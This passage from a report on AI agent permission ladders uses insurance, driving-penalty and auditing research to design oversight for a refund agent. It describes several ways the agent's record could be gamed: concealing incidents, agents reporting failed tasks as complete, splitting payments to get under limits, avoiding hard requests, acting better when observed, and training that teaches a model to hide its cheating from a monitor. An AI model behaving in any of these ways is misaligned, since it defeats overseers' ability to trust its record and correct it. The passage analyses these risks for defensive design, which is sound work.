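The Chinese result is good evidence that penalties can make people more careful, at least over the year or so it covers. But measuring the reform by collision claims would have made the gain in safety look almost twice as large as it was. The refund company could make the same mistake if it tightened its ladder and then counted only the incidents its staff chose to report.

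### Mixed results from France and Portugal

French car insurance multiplies a driver's premium by 1.25 after each accident, so an accident costs more when the premium is already high. With a reference premium of €1,000, having an accident instead of a clean year adds €300 to the next premium if the driver's coefficient (the multiplier on the reference premium) is 1, and about €375 if it is 1.25. Drivers who respond to the price should therefore take more care after an accident.

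*Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2011) reports that Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet looked for this pattern in 2003, allowing for hidden differences between drivers, and found no evidence of it. *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* extended the 2003 method to French data from 1995 to 1997 and found an effect only among drivers with less than 15 years of experience. Both studies had to infer the penalty's effect from drivers' own histories, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

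The Portuguese results show how incentives can interfere with sorting. *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Dynamic Model of Auto Insurance* (Jeziorski, Krasnokutskaya and Ceccarini, 2016) uses seven years of data from a large insurer to model how much care drivers choose to take. It then simulates Portugal's 18 premium classes twice, first with drivers assigned to classes at random and then with drivers who had spent 40 years under the real rules. The table gives the results for owners of cheap cars.

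| Class, from cheapest to most expensive | Accidents per 100 drivers a year, random assignment | Accidents per 100 drivers a year, real rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 13 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 18 | 6.6 | 8.2 |

With random assignment, every class has the same mix of drivers, so accident rates differ between classes only because of how much care drivers take. The average driver would have half as many accidents in class 15 as in class 1, because the penalties near class 15 are steep. In class 18, another accident adds little further penalty, so drivers take less care again.

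Under the real rules, class 15 has the lowest accident rate, although its drivers are riskier than average. A random group of drivers in that class would have had 3.7 accidents instead of 5.1. The penalties make bad drivers careful, so their records no longer reveal that they are riskier. Chance obscures most of the remaining differences between drivers. Even after 40 years, a driver's class explains less than 5% of the variation in how hard drivers find it to take care and how much they dislike risk.

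These figures come from simulations. The model assumes that drivers can change their risk to some extent, so the response to the penalties could have been negligible but not zero. If the model is right, the Portuguese system is worth having mainly because it makes people drive better.

The same thing could happen on a permission ladder. Suppose the team behind a refund agent checks its prompts every day while the agent is at level 1, and stops once it reaches level 4. The agent's record at level 1 would be better than its later work, for reasons unrelated to the reviewer.

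### Losing a licence instead of money

Penalty-point licences resemble a permission ladder more than insurance premiums do, because a driver who collects too many points loses the right to drive. In Quebec, points expire after two years, and the limit rose from 12 to 15 in 1990. An offence carries 2.4 points on average, so a driver typically needs about six offences within two years to lose the licence.

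Pinquet and colleagues studied about 40,000 licence holders there between 1983 and 1996 and found that drivers became more careful as their points approached the limit. This is convincing evidence of an incentive. Drivers with more points are riskier on average, so without an incentive their rate of offences should rise with their points.

Penalty points seem to deter mainly drivers who are close to losing their licence. Chandler (2012), in *Assessing the Impact of Deterrence on Road Safety*, used the dates on which old points expired to compare similar drivers with different numbers of points. The threat of losing their licence made no difference to drivers far from the limit, but it cut the chance of an offence by 50–80% among those near it. The Norwegian transport research institute TØI also found that drivers at risk of losing their licence committed fewer offences. Chandler, Morin and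 Penney (2023) found that when Quebec doubled its fines for extreme speeding in 2008 and began suspending licences on the spot, the effect was especially strong among drivers with many points.

On the refund ladder, an agent at level 4 drops a level after a single incident, so the people responsible for it always have something to lose. A rule that restricted agents only after eight incidents in a year would give those people little reason to act on the first few. The company could still use such a count to catch careless agents, but should not expect it to motivate anyone until an agent has six or seven incidents.

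Quebec also began basing insurance premiums on points in December 1992. Recorded offences fell from 17.6 to 15.4 per 100 drivers a year, and Pinquet and colleagues estimate that the new premiums reduced offences by 15%. They had no comparison group, because one public insurer covered every driver. Police officers may also have given more warnings instead of tickets once a ticket meant a higher premium, which would have reduced recorded offences even if people drove no better. But Dionne and Vanasse (1997), in *Une évaluation empirique de la nouvelle tarification de l’assurance automobile*, found that accidents fell too, which lenient policing would not explain.

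The effects of penalty points may not last. *How Effective Are Non‐Monetary Instruments for Safe Driving* (Abay, 2018) found that drivers in Denmark who had points reduced their offences by 9–34%. *Long-term effects of alternative deterrence policies* (Abay and Kahsay, 2018) found that this improvement faded after two years, whereas a conditional licence suspension had a lasting effect. Drivers also improved only on the type of offence they had been penalised for. Similarly, a team working on an AI agent might fix only the problems that the record counts, which is a reason to review the list of incidents regularly.

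Reviews of driver's license point systems differ on their long-term value. *Assessing the Impact of Point-based License Systems on Road Safety* (Alonso, Faus and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier results and estimated that the systems reduced deaths by 10% and non-fatal injuries by 9%. Only two of the 26 studies in the review followed the same people over time, so the others can't show whether individual drivers changed. *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, cites an analysis of 24 studies in which crashes, deaths and injuries fell by 15–20% at first, but the improvement had disappeared after a year and a half.

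SWOV warns that the effect will be short-lived if drivers are unlikely to be caught. The refund company's random audits of 5% of actions would find an incident by a careless agent only about once every 69 weeks. If the company had no other source of information, the people behind the agent would soon learn that incidents rarely had consequences.

### Restricting new drivers

Graduated driver licensing instead gives beginners narrow permissions and widens them later. Public Health Law Research's *Graduated driver licensing laws* describes typical American rules. New drivers first need a fully licensed adult in the car, and may then have to avoid driving at night or with more than one passenger before they get a full licence.

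Crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 fell substantially in the 15 years before 2014. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) credits graduated licensing for much of this, but also the recession, which led teenagers to drive less. It notes that crashes fell less among older teenagers, whom these programmes cover only in New Jersey.

Fewer crashes could mean that teenagers drive better or only that they drive less. *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure* (Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway, 2010) investigates this distinction. If graduated licensing programmes mainly taught lasting good habits, older teenagers who had been through them should have improved about as much as younger ones. They improved less, which suggests that the restrictions themselves cause much of the improvement among younger teenagers. This evidence is weak, because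 anyone who waits until 18 can usually skip the programme.

Restricting an agent's permissions is useful even if the agent learns nothing from it, since a refund agent at level 1 can't pay anyone without a person's approval.

### Stricter inspection after a violation

Firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. Harrington proposed in 1988 that they comply because the regulator keeps firms with bad records in a group that it inspects more often. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this model on 114 students, who decided in each round whether to comply with a rule.

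| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine for violating, per round | 10 | 150 |
| Effect on the next round | A violation that an inspector finds leads to the strict group | If an inspector finds compliance, the player has a 10% or 90% chance of returning to the lenient group |

Suppose compliance costs 200 per round. In the strict group, a violation costs 150 on average, so a player who thought about one round at a time would always violate. But with the 90% rule, each round of compliance gives the player a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where a violation costs only 10 on average. If each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another, as in the experiment, a player in the strict group would do better by complying whenever compliance cost less than about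 350. With the 10% rule, that limit would fall to about 170.

The weakness of the scheme is that the same player should violate in every lenient round, and over time would spend 69% of rounds in the lenient group. The scheme is still better than inspecting everyone equally. The regulator would inspect in about 29% of rounds, and if it spread those inspections evenly and always charged the maximum fine, a violation would cost 88 on average and nobody would comply.

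The students followed the theory only roughly. When compliance cost 200 and the chance of returning was 90%, they complied in 63% of strict rounds and 11% of lenient ones, compared with the 100% and 0% the theory predicts. Over time, these rates would still produce compliance in about 31% of rounds, the same as in theory, because some students complied in the lenient group and those who broke the rule in the strict group stayed there longer. The regulator would have to inspect slightly more often, in about 32% of rounds instead of 29%.

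An operator or insurer that rewards good records with less checking could create the same problem. A vendor might work hard to get its agents to level 4 and then put its engineers on something else. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) proposes moving firms into the strict group at random, whatever their records, and releasing them only after an inspector finds them in compliance. This needs fewer inspections than Harrington's rule, but it works only for a limited range of costs and fines. The refund company could borrow the idea by randomly choosing a few level 4 agents each month for a full review.

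An operator could also review what an agent did before an incident. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment with taxpayers, some of whom knew that a failed audit would lead to audits of their next few returns. Those taxpayers could cheat until they were caught and then behave for two rounds. Taxpayers complied more when a failed audit led to checks of their previous returns instead. Environmental regulators usually can't do this, because nobody can measure last year's emissions now. An operator can if it keeps complete logs, so an incident at level 4 could trigger a review of everything the agent did in the previous three months.

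### Who can respond when an agent has an incident

All this evidence concerns people and firms that bear the consequences of their records. A deployed model pays no premiums, and its weights don't change after an incident. Unless somebody changes the model or the software around it, the agent will be just as likely to make the same mistake again.

| Party | What it could change | What it loses when the company demotes an agent |
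|---|---|---|
| Model | Its actions, if somebody puts the record into its instructions or its training | Nothing directly |
| Operator | Prompts, tools, safeguards and the choice of model | The time that people spend approving actions |
| Vendor | The model itself | Nothing, unless customers leave or the contract includes a penalty |

The easiest way to try to influence a model with its record is to put the record into its instructions. The company could add a sentence such as "Incidents reduce the refunds you may pay without approval." Vaid's experiments on cheating agents give some reason to think this could matter. One line about which code would be accepted made cheating several times as common, but a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance only partly stopped the copying. Vaid changed what agents read about which work was accepted and did not threaten them with a loss of permissions,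 so such a threat could have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

The refund company could test this on its own agents by adding the sentence to 100 agents' instructions every other week and clearing their memories in between. Each agent would be compared with itself, so differences between careful and careless agents wouldn't distort the result. If the sentence reduced incidents by 28%, as the reform did for Chinese liability claims, the company would need about 20 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

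The company should also count how many refunds the agents complete. Jeziorski and colleagues point out that any driver can avoid accidents by leaving the car at home. An agent could keep its record clean by passing every difficult request to a person. If incidents and completed refunds both fell by 28%, the agents would be doing less work with the same care.

Training could have a more lasting effect. A vendor that collected incidents from its customers could train the next model to avoid them, and every copy would change at once. This could work even if the prospect of gaining or losing permissions didn't affect the model's behavior. But the result is a new model, so each customer would have to discount the old record when it installed the update. The training data would also have to include incidents that nobody noticed at first, or the vendor might teach the model to avoid only the mistakes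 that people catch.

The operator can usually respond fastest. If half of the careless agents' incidents come from one ambiguous line in the refund policy, the operator can rewrite that line the same afternoon. A vendor has less reason to act on one company's record, since 100 refund agents are probably a tiny part of its business. The company could give the vendor more reason by tying part of its fee to the incident rate, or by pooling records with other customers.

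### Charging the operator through a premium

An insurer could put a price on the operator's choices. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, from June 2026, proposes to calculate that price from the agent's trace, the log of its tool calls during a task. It combines the trace with what the customer has at stake, because deleting a file may be harmless in a test folder and ruinous in a live financial system. The premium is

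premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

where θ and λ are margins that the insurer chooses. The second term charges extra for work that is usually safe but occasionally disastrous.

In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer the same price for the same product produced an average error of $17,700 per task. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. Using the traces to set prices reduced the average error to $569. However, the rules that generated the simulated losses also use the traces, so some of that accuracy comes from the simulation's design. Experts checked 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295 without changes, which supports the rules but can't replace data from real claims.

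A more accurate premium does not prevent losses by itself. In tests on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, average losses in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% when the risk signal used to set the premium also triggered a control, such as a human review or a move to a protected test environment. The tests applied different rules to existing logs, so they measured what the controls could prevent. They did not measure whether a higher premium would persuade an operator to adopt the controls.

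Suppose the refund company has 50 careful and 50 careless agents, and each incident costs it €50. Suppose also that a €20,000 repair to the instructions would make the careless agents careful. The repair would prevent about 610 incidents a year, saving the company about €31,000.

| Arrangement | Company's yearly saving from the repair | Time to recover €20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | €31,000 | 8 months |
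| Full insurance, same premium whatever the record | €0 | Never |
| Full insurance, record has a credibility weight of 0.4 | €12,000 | 20 months |

The last row assumes the premium changes immediately, but in practice the company would probably have to wait for renewal. An uninsured operator that bears its own losses already has the strongest reason to make the repair. Insurance removes that reason, and experience rating restores part of it. The case for a premium is stronger when the agent's mistakes harm customers or other outsiders, because the operator might otherwise ignore those losses.

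### Does a permission ladder only sort?

A model may well have no reason to earn a promotion, so a permission ladder might sort agents without changing how the model behaves. Nothing in the evidence about drivers implies that a model would respond to the ladder, and an operator shouldn't count on it before running a test like the one above.

Sorting alone could still justify the ladder, because agents produce evidence much faster than drivers. A careful refund agent has about three incidents in one year, while a typical Portuguese driver has about three accidents in 40 years. In the long run, an agent's level on the refund ladder would explain about two thirds of the variation in incident rates between agents. The equivalent figure for Portuguese drivers is less than 5%.

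That advantage depends on the agents having different incident rates. If their rates were 0.75 and 0.94 per 1,000 actions instead of 0.26 and 1.44, their levels would explain only about 3% of the variation, and the ladder would be hardly better at sorting than the Portuguese one. A company that runs many copies of one model with the same instructions is probably in this situation. Its ladder would need some other use, such as limiting the damage from a fault or motivating the people who can repair it.

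The ladder can motivate those people without any premium, because demotions create work. Suppose half of a refund agent's 200 weekly actions are refunds and each approval takes two minutes. An agent at level 1 would need more than three hours of a reviewer's time every week. Of the 50 careless agents, about 28 would be at level 1 in any given week, so reviewing their refunds would take about 94 hours. A manager who pays for those hours has a good reason to find out what is wrong with the agents.

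The motive to repair agents is weaker if the team that writes the prompts doesn't pay for the reviewers, so the company should charge the review time to that team's budget. The motive is also weaker if the company sets its own ladder, because it can then save the 94 hours by lowering the standard for promotion instead of repairing its agents. An insurer or a large customer could prevent this by making the ladder a condition of the contract.

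## Finding and closing the ways to game the record

Any permission ladder that motivates people also gives them a reason to game it. A team that pays for the hours reviewers spend on its agents can lower that bill by fixing the agents or by keeping incidents out of the log, and keeping them out of the log may be cheaper.

Designers of reputation systems for online markets often test them only against sellers who cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated sellers who planned their cheating around the rules. These sellers succeeded against several published systems, even without knowing which system the market used. The refund company should test its ladder against somebody trying to beat it.

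### Hiding incidents

A driver saves money by paying for damage privately if reporting it would raise future premiums by more than the loss. So the driver hides losses below a certain threshold and reports those above it.

Liang and colleagues work out the barrier for a system with two classes. The premium is θ in the good class and κθ in the bad one, where κ is greater than 1. A driver who reports a loss this year will be in the bad class next year, and a driver who reports nothing will be in the good class, whichever class they are in now. A report therefore affects only next year's premium, which it raises by (κ − 1)θ. If the driver values a euro next year at δ euros today, the barrier is

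δ(κ − 1)θ

The researchers use a δ of 0.97 and a κ of 1.25. With a €1,000 premium, the driver would hide any loss below about €243. Raising κ to 1.5 doubles the surcharge and raises the barrier to €485. Losses between those two amounts would disappear from the insurer's records, even if people drove as before.

In the researchers' example, the average loss is about four times the premium, and only about 4% of losses fall below the barrier. Most of an agent's incidents are minor, so a team could have reason to hide a much larger share of them. The model assumes that drivers calculate their costs correctly, but the missing small claims after China's reform suggest that real drivers do something similar.

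The barrier can also change over time. *To report or not to report* (Enzi and Thonhauser, 2026) models a driver who leaves the expensive class only after a fixed period without reporting a claim, and each new report restarts that period. The paper finds no simple formula for the best barrier and calculates it numerically. The refund ladder has a similar rule, because four clean weeks in a row earn a promotion.

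Suppose level 4 saves a team €100 of review time a week compared with level 3. The next table leaves out discounting, later incidents and any further demotion to level 2.

| When the incident happens | Weeks at level 4 that a report costs | Most the team would pay to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| At level 4 | 4 | €400 |
| At level 3, in the first week of a clean run | 1 | €100 |
| At level 3, in the second week | 2 | €200 |
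| At level 3, in the fourth week | 4 | €400 |

At level 3, the temptation is greatest just before a promotion, so the company should check that week's work most carefully.

The team could hide an incident by repaying the customer from its own budget or by recording a mistaken refund as a goodwill payment. A vendor that hosts the agent could leave entries out of the log, and the agent could report a failed task as complete. All of these would produce differences between the log and outside evidence. Suppose the log contains 40 incidents for one quarter, and customers complained about 30 incidents, 20 of which are in the log. The log then contains two thirds of the incidents that customers complained about. If it also contains two thirds of the other incidents, there were 60 in total, and 10 appear in neither source. The true number would be higher if the team hides small incidents that customers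 also tend to miss.

The main remedy is to have somebody other than the party being judged write the record. Sato calculates every score from a log that separate software signs and nobody may edit afterwards. The agent can't delete an entry, but somebody still has to notice when a refund in the log went to the wrong person. Sato also counts sessions that the operator cuts short, so that an agent can't avoid a bad mark by triggering its own shutdown. Operators must log any change to how quickly old scores fade, because slow fading would preserve flattering ones.

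People can still game Sato's design by marking a reversed action as the result of outside events, such as bad weather, which excludes it from the agent's score. A team that wants its agent promoted could overuse this exemption, so someone outside the team should approve each use.

The company can also make reporting cheaper than hiding. Let r be the number of weeks at level 4 that a reported incident costs, F the number that a hidden incident costs if the company discovers it, and d the chance of discovery. Reporting is the better choice when

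r < d × F

If r is four weeks and complaints reveal half of all hidden incidents, F must be more than eight weeks. If the company relies on random audits of 5% of actions, F must be more than 80 weeks. Lowering r to one week reduces these figures to two and 20 weeks. The company can demote the agent more gently for incidents that teams report and still count them in full when it estimates the agent's risk.

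### Starting again under a new name

A driver with a bad record may leave the insurer instead of paying the higher premium, which Ragulina calls malus evasion. In the model by Liang and colleagues, switching doesn't help because the competing insurer uses the same class for the driver. An agent's record is easier to leave behind. The agent usually can't register itself again, but its operator can deploy the same model and instructions under a new name, and a vendor can rename its product.

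Parties with bad records gain from taking a new name if newcomers get better terms than they do. Suppose an agent has had six incidents in 4,000 actions, and its credibility estimate is 1.25 incidents per 1,000 actions. A new name would lower that estimate to the group average of 0.85. Under Sato's rules, every new agent starts with scores of 0.5, so an agent whose scores have fallen to 0.3 would also gain by starting again.

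In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in a model of an online community. Members meet at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everybody can see the history attached to a name, but a new name costs nothing.

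If members of a community can't change their names, they can cooperate almost all the time by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can easily take a new name can avoid the punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community then needs a convention under which newcomers cooperate with established members, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Members then gain nothing by cheating and returning under a new name, because they would have to go through this newcomer period again.

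The dues apply to honest newcomers too. If 10% of members leave each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff is about 5% lower than under full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable convention does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Imposing dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare honest newcomers, because with enough members, somebody cheats by accident in almost every round.

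Starting every agent at level 1 of the refund ladder is a form of dues. A careful agent takes 16 weeks on average to reach level 4, nearly a third of its working life if the company replaces it after a year. Friedman and Resnick find that starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient than having them pay dues to established members, because nobody receives what newcomers give up by starting small. But the members in their model differ in history but not in skill. The refund company also uses the slow start to find out which agents are careful, so the delay has some value.

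An agent gains nothing from a new name as long as new agents start in the worst position on the ladder. But some useful rules leave an agent with a bad record worse off than a new one. For example, if the company bars an agent from level 4 because it had eight incidents in the past year, the agent could reach that level in 12 weeks under a new name. Rules based on a long record therefore require an identity that the agent's operator can't replace.

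Friedman and Resnick discuss three ways to make names less disposable:

- An entry fee for each name discourages people from changing names. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude poor honest members.
- A bond is a deposit that a member loses for misconduct. It requires a central authority to judge the case, which is a drawback on the open internet but not for an insurer or a company that hires outside agents.
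- A trusted intermediary can give each person only one identifier for each community. Cryptography can keep the intermediary from learning which identifier belongs to whom.

The single identifier for agents should probably belong to the firm responsible for them, with a separate record under it for each configuration. The company would then notice if a "new" agent arrived soon after an old one was demoted and had the same model, instructions and payment account.

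A vendor could also start many agents at once and offer only the ones with good records. About 3% of careless agents reach level 4 of the refund ladder without an incident. If a vendor ran 20 of them, it would have a 47% chance of getting at least one clean record by luck. The remedy is to register every agent before its trial and judge the vendor on all of them.

### Spending a good record on one large action

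*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who has to decide whether to trust another person with unknown motives. The other person can demonstrate reliability only through actions, so even an unreliable person benefits from behaving well for a while. At some point, that person may gain more by exploiting the reputation.

A ladder deters this only if the future access that a cheat would lose is worth more than the gain. Suppose a party values each week of access at 0.95 times the week before and expects no further incidents. Losing level 4 for n weeks then costs

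0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ = 19 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

weeks of access at today's value.

| Rule | Weeks without level 4 | Largest gain it deters, in weeks of access | The same gain if a week is worth €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ladder | 2 | 1.9 | €185 |
| Refund ladder | 4 | 3.5 | €352 |
| Reset ladder | 9 | 7.0 | €703 |
| Permanent ban | All | 19 | €1,900 |

An agent at level 4 can issue a single refund of €1,000. Only the permanent ban would deter misuse of one such refund, and even the ban would not deter misuse of two. On the refund ladder, the same party could misuse the agent, complete four clean weeks and repeat this cycle about ten times a year.

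The gain would usually go to a person rather than the model. An employee, or a contractor about to leave, might steer the agent into refunding a friend. An outside attacker who takes control of an agent does not care about its future access, so none of the rules in the table would deter the attack. This is a practical reason for the ceiling that Zhang and Zhang apply however good the record is.

Penalties also deter less as the end of a record approaches. Kerr and Cohen call this the exit problem and consider it extremely difficult to solve. If the company discards all records when a new model arrives, a permanent ban with 12 weeks left takes away 8.7 weeks of access, and a ban in the last week takes away none. Ragulina's design for car insurance puts part of the penalty into a deductible, which drivers pay towards each claim even if they leave the insurer after the accident. A company could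 similarly hold back part of a contractor's fee until customers have had time to complain.

Delays in discovering cheating create a larger problem. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, buyers learned whether a seller had cheated them only after 14 days, and under some systems the seller could keep cheating until then. If a refund agent makes 100 refunds a week at the €1,000 limit, it could pay out €200,000 in two weeks. The company therefore needs to cap the total value of an agent's unconfirmed refunds as well as the size of each refund.

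In Basic Trunits, a scheme Kerr and Cohen describe, a seller needs a certain number of trust units for each sale, depending on its value. The system holds these units until the buyer confirms the sale, so the seller can't use them to support two sales at once. The seller earns more units if the sale was honest and forfeits the held units if it wasn't. But a seller with steady business accumulates more units than it needs and can cheat with the surplus, so an operator that copies the scheme should set a maximum balance.

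A forgiving ladder needs these separate limits on stakes because it can't deter much misuse on its own. If the company relied on the refund ladder alone, it would have to limit unconfirmed refunds to about €350 per agent, which would rule out the €1,000 refund. It can allow larger refunds if something else makes misuse unprofitable, such as payment software that sends money only to the card that paid for the order.

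Raising the stakes gradually helps, but it doesn't reveal who can be trusted with the largest ones. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an adviser who informs a decision-maker whose interests may conflict with the adviser's. If the conflict may be large, the best arrangement for both is to begin with unimportant decisions and move on to important ones. A decision-maker with conflicting interests often behaves well early to keep receiving good advice, but in the last period there is no future advice to protect. The good early behavior is useful in itself, but it is weak evidence of what the decision-maker will do at the end.

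Chance errors make occasional misuse harder to recognise. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders whose information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders also make false predictions, a dishonest one can mislead the market repeatedly without being fully found out.

The refund company faces the same difficulty. A careful agent averages 2.7 accidental incidents a year. If somebody also misused it four times a year, it would still have a 71% chance of staying below the limit of eight incidents. The company is more likely to catch the misuse by looking at what the incidents have in common. Accidents should be spread over many customers and amounts, while misuse may repeatedly involve the same account or begin soon after the agent gains access to larger refunds.

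### Improving the ratio without improving the work

Because an incident rate is a ratio, a party can improve it without preventing any mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 8,000 actions on simple requests, with 0.5 incidents per 1,000 actions, and 2,000 actions on difficult requests, with 5 incidents per 1,000.

| What changes | Actions | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 actions | Actions on difficult requests |
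|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 14 | 1.4 | 2,000 |
| The agent avoids difficult requests | 8,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It adds 10,000 harmless lookups | 20,000 | 14 | 0.7 | 2,000 |
| It splits each difficult action into five steps | 18,000 | 14 | 0.8 | 10,000 smaller steps |
| It passes 90% of all requests to people | 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 200 |

Any of the three parties could cause these changes. An operator can send difficult requests to another team, and a vendor can train a model to refuse them. An agent might do either without intending to improve its record, but the effect on the incident rate is the same whatever the motive.

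To detect avoidance, the company can compare an agent's incidents with the number expected for the requests it handled. The agent that avoids difficult requests had four incidents on 8,000 simple actions, and an average agent would also have had four. Its ratio of actual to expected incidents is 1 both before and after it began avoiding difficult requests, so it has not improved. This comparison works only if someone other than the agent or its team decides which requests are difficult. Assigning requests at random is safer still, because neither the agent nor its team can then choose them.

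Extra lookups and smaller steps don't lower the agent's incident rate if the company divides incidents by customer requests instead of actions. Splitting a payment can also get around a spending limit. An agent at level 2 may pay up to €50 without approval, so it could pay a €180 refund as four payments of €45. The payment software should add up all refunds for the same order, and all refunds to the same customer over a longer period. A sudden rise in the number of payments per order would reveal the attempt.

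An agent that passes most requests to people doesn't change its rate in the table, but it makes clean weeks more likely. The company counts a week as clean only if the agent took at least 200 actions, which prevents it from gaining wider permissions this way. Counting the requests each agent finishes by itself would reveal the attempt.

It is hard to penalize unnecessary questions without discouraging necessary ones. Sato lowers an agent's score slightly if a person approves its request in under 30 seconds, on the assumption that the question was trivial. But a tired reviewer may approve a serious request just as quickly. Sato also lowers an agent's score for judgement sharply if it urgently needs a person's decision and nobody answers in time, even though it was right to ask. A model trained on this score could learn to ask less often when people are busy. The company should count an unanswered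 request against whoever was supposed to answer it.

Two other details of Sato's scoring could reward the wrong behavior. An agent that ends a session itself gets a neutral mark for effectiveness, while one that runs out of time gets a slightly negative mark, so an agent could score better by abandoning difficult tasks early. Successful sessions with at least ten steps also count for more, because Sato treats length as a sign of complexity, so an agent could gain credit by stretching a simple task to ten steps. The operator could avoid both problems by grading each task's difficulty before the agent starts.

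### Behaving better under observation

A record made under observation is a good guide to unobserved work only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is observed. Suppose a refund agent has 0.26 incidents per 1,000 actions when it recognises that somebody is checking its work and 1.44 when it doesn't. It would climb the ladder like a careful agent. At level 4, if the company discovered only a tenth of the agent's incidents, the recorded rate would be 0.14, which is better than a careful agent's true rate, so the agent would stay at that level.

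Research from 2025 suggests that this concern is realistic. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best models told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. Both models and people found this easier with transcripts of agents at work than with ordinary chats.

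Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, when they were aware of being tested than when they were not. A model can therefore pass a test partly because it has recognised it. These were artificial tests of particular models, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a refund agent.

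A company can reduce the problem by reviewing completed refunds selected at random from the full log, because nothing marks them out to the agent while it works. The company can compare the results with those from announced reviews of similar requests. For the agent described above, 10,000 actions under announced review would contain about three incidents, and 10,000 selected afterwards would contain about 14. A gap that large would be hard to explain by chance. The agent might have recognised the announced reviews, or the requests might have differed, but either explanation would be a reason not to base promotions on those reviews.

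An agent's team may also take more care during a trial than after the promotion, or use a stronger model for the trial. The company can check for this by recording the model version and instructions with every action, and can treat an undisclosed change as a reason to suspend the promotion.

### Training a model on its record

A vendor can use recorded incidents to train a better model, but penalizing recorded incidents in training can lower their rate in two ways. If an agent has incidents at rate p and the company records a share d of them, the recorded rate is p × d. Training can reduce p by making the agent more careful, or reduce d by making its mistakes harder to notice.

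If a careless agent has 1.44 incidents per 1,000 actions and the company records 80% of them, the recorded rate will be 1.15. Suppose a newly trained model brings the recorded rate down to 0.58. The company can't tell from the record alone whether the true rate has halved to 0.72 or is still 1.44, with the company now recording only 40% of incidents.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a second model found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning, which made the reasoning less useful as evidence. One model's trick could also spread to others that see its work, as happened in Vaid's experiments with teams of agents.

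Vendors should still respond to incidents. They can train a model on examples of what it should have done, which is less likely to teach it to avoid detection than penalizing it for each recorded incident. The operator should also keep one source of evidence out of training. It could share incidents from its log and from complaints with the vendor, but keep its random audit results private and use them only to check the new model. If the recorded incident rate fell by half and the audited rate did not, the training would probably have made incidents less visible rather than less common.

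The private audits have to be large enough to show the difference. If the refund company audits 5% of the work of 100 agents, it checks 1,000 actions a week. At the average rate of 0.85 incidents per 1,000 actions, it would find about 22 incidents in half a year. If the rate then really fell by half, it would find about 11 in the next half-year. Even that difference could occasionally arise by chance, and the vendor may release two more models in the meantime. The company should therefore audit a much larger share of the work in the weeks before and after each update.

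## Comparing a permission ladder with static tiers

A permission ladder needs a complete log, regular audits, rules for new models and defences against gaming. An operator can avoid much of this work by using static tiers, which are permission levels set in advance that don't change with the agent's track record.

### Published levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it. A collaborator shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. An approver steps in only for consequential decisions, and an observer watches and can stop the agent in an emergency.

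Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as the developer's choice, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent can work at a low level if it has to consult the user before every action, while an agent that only does calculations can run unattended all day. They suggest that an outside body could issue certificates describing how autonomously an agent behaves, to inform other developers whose systems interact with it.

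*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil decides how much autonomy to give a system. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. This rating sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow, from A1 to A5. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they try a lower one. A system that is too risky even at A1, where a person starts every task, has to be redesigned.

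ExxonMobil runs two systems one level below what they are capable of. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work towards a goal without supervision (A4), but a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3). The second helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (A3), but it only gives advice (A2), because a wrong equipment choice is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

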